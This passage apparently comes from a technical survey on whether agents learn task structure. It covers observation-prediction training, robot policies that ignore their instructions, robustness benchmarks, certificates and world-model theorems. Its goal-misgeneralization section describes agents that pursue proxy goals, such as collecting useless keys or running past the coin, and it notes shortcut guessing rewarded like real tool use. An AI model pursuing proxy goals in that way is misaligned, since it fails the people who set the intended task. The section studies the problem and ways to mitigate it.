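where A is the set of action tokens, O is the set of observation tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each token after those before it. Setting λ = 0 gives the usual training on actions alone, and ActObs uses λ = 1. To predict what a command will print, the model has to learn something about what the command does. The same network therefore learns a policy and a form of world model.

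The researchers trained models of two sizes on 50,000 recordings of command-line work, then trained them further with reinforcement learning on other tasks. The table gives their success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, measured either on a single attempt or as at least one success in 16 attempts.

| Model size and attempts | Actions only, before RL | ActObs, before RL | Actions only, after RL | ActObs, after RL |
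|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, one attempt | 4.5% | 4.4% | 5.6% | 7.2% |
| 4 billion, 16 attempts | 16.9% | 18.0% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| 8 billion, one attempt | 9.2% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| 8 billion, 16 attempts | 24.7% | 22.5% | 23.6% | 27.0% |

Predicting observations gave little or no advantage before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the smaller ActObs model scored higher on single attempts, while the larger one scored lower on single attempts but higher over 16. Some of these differences are small. For example, the smaller models' gap over 16 attempts is 1.1 points, less than the standard error of either score. The standard errors also leave out variation between training runs. On a separate test of code editing, ActObs scored higher at both sizes after reinforcement learning, by 4.2 and 1.5 points on single attempts.

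The order of training seems to matter. Most of the advantage disappeared when other models learned to predict observations first and actions afterwards. The later training on actions may have overwritten what they had learned, since training on actions alone made a model worse at predicting terminal output.

ActObs models also kept more variety in their choices during reinforcement learning, which could explain why they gained from repeated attempts. But greater randomness was not enough by itself, since making the action-only model's choices equally random changed its scores by at most 0.7 points.

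### Removing the original image

An agent that works with images may call a tool and then largely ignore the result. Suppose it has to read a small sign in a photograph. It can crop and enlarge the sign, but it can also guess from the original photograph, and a correct guess earns the same reward.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reframe*, made it harder for a model to guess from the photograph. During reinforcement learning, they removed the original image with probability 0.5 after the first successful tool call, leaving the model with the question, its earlier text and whatever the tool had returned. Observational dropout in control tasks similarly makes an agent rely on its world model, but here the agent has to rely on evidence it has gathered itself. The original image is always present in actual use, and the model also trains with it in the other half of its attempts.

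The removal makes some attempts harder regardless of what the model does. The training method rewards attempts that do better than others at the same question, so comparing all of them together would penalise a good crop whose image was removed. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared attempts only with others that had the same random assignment.

On a measure of how much a model's answers depend on what its tools return, the final model scored 75.5, and the best of four earlier agents scored 41.9. Access to tools raised the final model's average score on seven image benchmarks by 5.2 points, compared with at most 1.5 points for the other agents. The final model had also gone through a second stage of training, in which the software replaced poor crops with good ones.

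A comparison within the first stage comes closer to testing the effect of removing the image. Access to tools added 3.8 points for a model trained with this method and just under 2 points for a model rewarded only for correct answers. But the first model was also rewarded for cropping the right part of the image, so its larger gain could come from better crops as well as from greater reliance on them.

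## What robustness to altered observations does and does not guarantee

An agent that keeps working when its observations change may seem to have understood its task. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The agent performs about as well with altered observations as with the original ones.
2. It therefore relies on something that the alteration preserves.
3. It has therefore learned the structure of the task.

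In the two-door task, repainting the doors doesn't affect the agent that follows the lamp or the one that follows the wall pattern, because both rely on cues that repainting leaves unchanged. Only the lamp, however, is part of the task's structure. An agent that always opens the left door is even more robust, since it succeeds half the time regardless of changes to the lamp, the wall or the paint.

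An agent may succeed under altered observations and still normally rely on what the alteration removes. Suppose it follows a lamp when the lamp is lit and a wall when the lamp is dark. Covering the lamp in training levels doesn't lower its success. The test shows that the remaining information was enough, but not what the agent uses when everything is visible.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

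Vision-language-action models are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, the robot benchmark from the behavioural-cloning experiments. LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In the Object suite, a robot arm picks up a named grocery item and puts it in a basket.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered seven aspects of these tasks, including the wording of the instructions. Rewording reduced success less on average than nearly all the other changes. One policy, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 97.1% originally. This does not show that it understands paraphrases, because its success in the Object suite hardly changed when the instruction was blank. When it was told to fetch a different object in the same scene, success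 fell almost to zero, and it tended to fetch the original object.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. A policy told to pick up the salad dressing made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. It picked up a can of alphabet soup put in the dressing's place, and when the researchers removed the dressing altogether, it grasped the air.

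A policy can succeed this way because each scene in the Object suite comes with one target, so the image alone identifies the task. With ten equally common tasks, the instruction by itself provides 3.3 bits of information about which object to fetch, but it adds 0 bits once the policy has seen the image. LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by small shifts in the objects' starting positions, so a policy that has learned to identify the task from the scene also passes the test. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of robot training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique, so training on such data does little to make policies attend to wording.

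Instructions matter more when the scene doesn't determine the task. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". The policy π0, combined with the paper's own steering method, still succeeded 96.2% of the time in the Object suite but only 5.4% in the Goal suite, where the same scene allows several tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT followed the instruction when that was the only cue, but not when the layout predicted the task. Without a usable instruction in an ambiguous scene, it performed a default task, such as turning on the stove.

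These results are hard to reconcile with a finding by Fei and colleagues, who report that blank instructions significantly reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance only in the Long suite. It is unclear why the findings disagree, but the later results make more sense, because a policy cannot know which of several possible tasks to do without an instruction.

### Sensitive to words but not to their meaning

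In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four newer policies, two of which, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, also learn to predict future images. The researchers kept each Object scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within the arm's reach. In a separate test, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence and measured success at the original task.

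| Policy | Went for the newly named object | Went for the original object | Success with random sentence, Object | Success with random sentence, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 64.9% | 11.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 87.0% | 4.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 49.2% | 12.0% |

With the original instructions, all four policies succeeded at least 97% of the time in both suites. A random sentence lowered their success even in the Object suite, where the image identifies the target, so the text does affect them. Yet when the instruction named a different object, they almost always went for the original one. Someone who tested these policies only with random sentences might take the drop as evidence that they follow instructions. Failure under scrambling can therefore be as misleading as success, because unfamiliar text may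 disrupt a policy that makes little use of the meaning of ordinary text.

The two policies that the researchers also tried on physical robots behaved similarly. π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T N1.7 in 94.2%.

Different training data can largely correct the problem. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes in which several actions are possible and only the instruction identifies the right one. In one task, the target stands among five objects of other kinds. After training on such scenes, π0.5 reached the named object in 74% of test scenes, and in 72% when the instruction named another visible object in the same scenes. Choosing among the six objects at random would succeed about 17% of the time.

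The same policy still reached for something in every scene when the instruction was blank, and in 99% of scenes when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. It had learned to use the instruction to decide what to grasp, but not whether to grasp. This is probably because all its demonstrations showed a robot picking something up.

### Robustness to one kind of change

An agent can cope with one kind of change and fail badly under another. The table gives success rates for four of the policies Fei and colleagues tested. "Arm" means the robot arm started in a different pose.

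| Policy | Original | Background | Light | Image noise | Camera position | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 80.0% | 59.1% | 25.3% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

The ranking of the four policies depends on what is altered. UniVLA was the worst when the camera moved and the best when the arm started in a new pose. π0 handled image noise better than OpenVLA-OFT, but it nearly always failed when the camera moved.

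Several policies tolerated changes in lighting, but this seems to have depended partly on a second camera on the robot's wrist rather than on an ability to recognise objects under any light. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera's image, policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials, but success fell to nearly zero when both images were black. The wrist camera is close to the objects, so lighting changes its images less. When the light changed, success generally fell much more for policies without one.

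Several policies also coped well when the researchers added unfamiliar objects to the scene, but their success fell sharply when the target was moved. Coping with the added objects therefore doesn't establish that the policies had learned which object matters. They may have learned mainly where the target usually is. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, two policies stopped succeeding altogether once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, and π0.5 did so at about 0.4 units.

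Newer policies do better overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that π0.5 scored 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus, the benchmark that Fei and colleagues built from their alterations. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% for another policy, ABot-M0, which scored 96.8% on the standard tasks. The LIBERO-Plus scores average over all seven kinds of change, so a policy can score well overall and still have a serious weakness in one of them.

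Training on varied scenes helps more with some changes than with others. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. This raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new arm pose.

Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. If moving the camera lowers success from 97% to 60% and noise lowers it to 77%, success under both would be 0.60 × 0.77 / 0.97 = 48% if the effects were independent. When Fei and colleagues applied pairs of changes to OpenVLA-OFT, it consistently did worse than this calculation predicts. A policy that passes a separate test for each change may therefore still fail when several occur at once, as they often would outside a laboratory.

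### Skill without the intended goal

An agent can score well on measures of skill while pursuing the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in a maze with keys and chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. Opening a chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent moved around the maze competently but went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

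Parts of a single agent can also learn different substitutes for the goal. The CoinRun agent had a critic, which estimated future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. To compare the two parts, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, but the actor ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Predicting the agent's behavior from the critic's estimates would therefore have given the wrong answer.

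*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses when training permits such errors. It compares the true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching a corner where the cheese usually lies. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than a threshold C short of the best true reward. It is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal.

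Suppose total reward lies between 0 and 1 and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. Training finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If α ≤ ε, that policy may pursue the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is too small for training to rule out. If a fraction β of later levels are distinguishing, its average loss across all later levels can exceed βC.

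The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive training. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, although the agent would have lost at most 2% of its reward by ignoring the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels where its regret is highest. Regret is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. Their goal is a policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. If the agent can tell which level it is in, some policy has no regret on any level, so any policy within ε of the minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level and on any mixture of these levels it meets later. In practice, a second program searches for levels with high regret. For example, if the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, this program can produce levels where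 the cheese is somewhere else.

In the grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than training on a fixed mixture of levels. They still failed in some cases because they did not always find the policy the theorem describes.

The guarantee applies only if the program can build levels that reveal the wrong goal, and if the reward in those levels is correct. It gives no protection in the two-door task if the wall matches the treasure in every level the program can make. Partial observability also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the program can make rooms with matching walls and rooms with random ones, but the agent can't tell which kind it is in. An agent that always follows the lamp has a regret of 10 percentage points in rooms with matching walls, and one that always follows the wall has a regret of 40 points in rooms with random walls. Following the wall 20% of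 the time when the two disagree gives a regret of 8 points in both kinds of room. No policy has a lower worst-case regret, so the guarantee can only ensure that regret stays close to 8 points.

### Valid moves without a coherent map

A test may also accept too many answers. Suppose a building has six rooms in a ring, with a door between each pair of neighbors. If a program is asked to name a possible next move, it can always answer "clockwise" and be right without keeping track of which room it is in.

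A better test compares a program's predictions after different routes. Going three rooms clockwise leads to the same place as going three rooms anticlockwise, so a program with a coherent map should make the same predictions after either route. Its predictions after going only two rooms clockwise should sometimes differ from those. A program can fail both comparisons and still never propose an impossible move.

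The robot policies gave a similar result when Zhou and colleagues combined two tasks. The policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both. Success on each task did not show that the policy could do both in sequence, though that is also harder than keeping track of a place.

### Guarantees for small changes

For some alterations, a proof can replace testing. Suppose a policy scores each action and takes the one with the highest score. If a change of size d in the observation can change any score by at most Ld, and the best action leads by a margin of g, then no change smaller than g/(2L) can alter the choice. Such a change can lower the best action's score by less than g/2 and raise any other score by less than g/2, so the same action still scores highest. The proof covers every change within this limit, including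 those an adversary chooses.

Limiting how much altered observations can change a policy's choices at each step also limits the reward lost over a whole episode. Suppose altering an observation within the permitted range changes a memoryless policy's choice with probability at most ε. If two copies of the policy run with matched random numbers, one on clean observations and one on altered ones, they stay in the same state until they first choose differently. The chance that this happens within H steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^H. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss can't exceed this limit. With ε = 0.001, the limit is about 0.095 for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.63, which is too loose to be much use.

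Some architectures guarantee robustness to large changes in observations. The sensory-neuron agent behaves the same for every order of its inputs, as long as the order stays fixed during the episode.

A certificate guarantees that small enough errors in an agent's observations won't change its choice, but not that the choice is right. Suppose the wall-follower reads the pattern as −1 for stripes and +1 for dots, and opens the left door if the reading is below zero. No error smaller than 1 can change its choice, so its certificate is as good as that of a lamp-follower that reads its lamp the same way. It still fails in rooms with random walls, because replacing stripes with dots changes the reading by 2. An agent that always opens the left door has an even stronger certificate, because no error of any size can change its choice.

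The permitted range also has to match the changes an agent will meet. A limit on how much each pixel may change can cover faint noise, but it usually won't cover a slight camera movement, which can change many pixels by a large amount even though the scene is the same.

### How choices reveal a world model

We can conclude more about agents that do well at many different tasks, because their choices reveal what they take the probabilities to be. Suppose the lamp-follower maximises expected reward and can take a sure reward instead of opening a door. If it opens the door when the sure reward is 0.85 but takes the reward when it is 0.95, it must be treating the lamp as between 85% and 95% reliable.

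Changes to the environment can reveal the same number. Suppose the agent knows that, after the lamp lights up, someone will move the treasure to the left door with probability x. If the lamp is 90% reliable and points right, the right door is correct with probability 0.9(1 − x), so the agent should switch to the left door when x exceeds about 0.44. If the lamp were only 70% reliable, the agent should switch when x exceeds about 0.29. An agent that chooses well for every value of x therefore acts as if it knows how reliable the lamp is.

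A 2025 theorem by Richens, Everitt and Abel extends this idea to whole environments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) restates it. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach this state, take this action and arrive in that state", and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal's depth is the number of such conditions in its longest sequence.

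Suppose that, for every goal of depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances, an outsider can estimate any transition probability p by giving it goals and watching what it does. The estimate is wrong by at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and n = 201, this is about 0.05. The outsider needs to know the states and actions, but not the probabilities or anything about the agent's internal workings.

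Cifuentes gives a simpler proof that uses choices between two goals. Suppose a robot on a certain square sometimes slips when it tries to move forward, so that each attempt succeeds with an unknown probability p. The agent can satisfy either of these goals:

- Turn left first. Then succeed in the next r attempts to move forward from that square.
- Turn right first. Then slip in the next m attempts.

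Every attempt counts, so the robot can't retry after a wrong result, but it can always return to the square between attempts. The best chance of achieving the first goal is therefore p^r, and the best chance for the second is (1 − p)^m. An optimal agent's first turn shows which of these is larger.

Suppose p is really 0.3. With one success against three slips, the agent turns right, because 0.7³ = 0.343 is more than 0.3. With one success against four slips, it turns left, because 0.7⁴ = 0.240 is less than 0.3. An outsider who sees only these two turns can calculate that p is between 0.276 and 0.318. Asking about two successes against seven slips narrows the range to 0.295–0.318. With longer goals, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

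### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random. Such an agent could divide its choices between the two goals, so the outsider looks at which turn is more likely. The proof requires δ to be less than ½ because an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first turn, then pursues that goal as well as possible, always gets at least half the best chance of success and reveals nothing about p. The guarantee is also weaker for these agents. With p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the error is at most about 0.07 instead of 0.05.

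The theorem still holds under partial observability, even if every state looks the same to the agent and it never knows where it is. This is because the goals in the proof require very little navigation. After its first turn, the agent can move at random, and it will eventually make the required attempts without knowing that it has. The only decision that matters is which goal to choose, and that depends on p.

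This result depends on how the framework defines goals. Goals refer to the true states, even when the agent can't see them, and the agent isn't penalized for taking a very long time. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for delay might make the result false. The result fails if goals refer only to observations, because when all observations are the same, an agent can be optimal for every such goal without knowing anything about how the states are connected.

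These assumptions make the theorem hard to apply to the experiments with altered observations. Most of those agents had one goal, or a few similar ones, and the researchers measured success on a limited set of levels. Coping with noise, shuffled inputs or new names doesn't show that an agent can succeed at nearly every goal of a given depth. An outsider can't use the theorem to recover a world model from an agent that balances a pole in many kinds of noise, since even a wrong model can be enough for that task.

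### Recoverable, represented and used

An outsider can recover a probability from an agent's choices even if that probability appears nowhere inside the agent. Suppose the robot's program is a table that lists the correct first turn for each pair of goals: right for one success against three slips, left for one success against four, and so on. The outsider can estimate p from these turns, although the program neither stores p nor calculates with it. A table covering every pair of long goals would be enormous, so a real agent might well learn something more compact, but the theorem does not require it to. A small table could hold the answers to all the questions in Cifuentes's proof, because the number of questions grows only in proportion to n.

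An agent may hold information that has no effect on its choices. Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes on the parts of two robot policies that process the instruction. When the instruction was changed to request a different object, the probes identified that object almost perfectly, but the policies nearly always went for the original one. Because the instruction named the object, the probes' success shows only that the name survived processing. Changing the name also altered the movements that the researchers read from the policies' intermediate layers, so the information had some influence, but usually not enough to change which object the arm picked up.

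To explain this, Jiang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of input contributed to the policies' movements. For π0.5 on LIBERO, the instruction contributed between 25.6% and 27.9%, and images and other inputs made up the rest. This share is a doubtful explanation for the failures because it apparently varied little across the suites, yet with a random sentence π0.5 succeeded 64.9% of the time in the Object suite and only 11.7% in the Goal suite. The size of a contribution may also be a poor measure of its importance, since a small contribution from one word can be enough to select an object and a large one may affect only how the arm moves.

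Jiang and colleagues also found that further training on robot tasks reorganised the policies' internal representations. Differences between representations mainly reflected which object the instruction named before this training, and which scene the policy was in afterwards. This fits the policies' behaviour well, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not establish the cause.

### Tests for a stronger claim

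A test that changes only irrelevant features can't distinguish an agent that has learned the task from one that ignores its observations. The tester also has to change something that matters and check that the agent responds correctly. In the two-door task, this means reversing the wall and the lamp separately.

| Agent | Reverse the wall only | Reverse the lamp only |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the lamp | Same door | Other door |
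| Follows the wall | Other door | Same door |
| Always opens the left door | Same door | Same door |

Only the lamp-follower gives the right response in both columns, but the agent that uses the wall when the lamp is dark would also pass. To tell the two apart, the tester should also reverse the wall with the lamp off. The lamp-follower would then have to guess, while the other agent would change doors.

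For robot policies, this means combining instructions and scenes that did not occur together in training. Jiang and colleagues built a matched set of ten Object scenes with six possible targets in each, or 60 combinations. The standard benchmark tests only ten of them, pairing each scene with the target that belongs to it. The other 50 show whether the policy follows the instruction or the scene. *LA4VLA* (2026) similarly kept the instructions but replaced their original images with others from the same scene. Opposite instructions had seemed to produce clearly different movements with the original images, but they no longer did with the replacements.

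When agents train on different views of the same task, testing each agent on both views can show that its skill depends on the view it trained on, as it did for the language models trained on compact prompts. Testers should also separately measure whether the agent chose the right target and whether it carried out the action. Zhao and colleagues found that GR00T N1.7 reached the named object in 76% of scenes but lifted it in only 17%. An overall success rate would have hidden how often it chose the right object.

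To support claims about what an agent represents and uses, researchers need to intervene on the representation, as in the earlier edit from "lamp left" to "lamp right". For a robot policy, they could change the encoded target from "tomato sauce" to "barbecue sauce" and compare the effect with that of random edits of the same size. If the arm still reaches for the tomato sauce, the policy may not use the edited information, or it may have another copy of the original in a different layer. Editing several layers at once would help distinguish these explanations.
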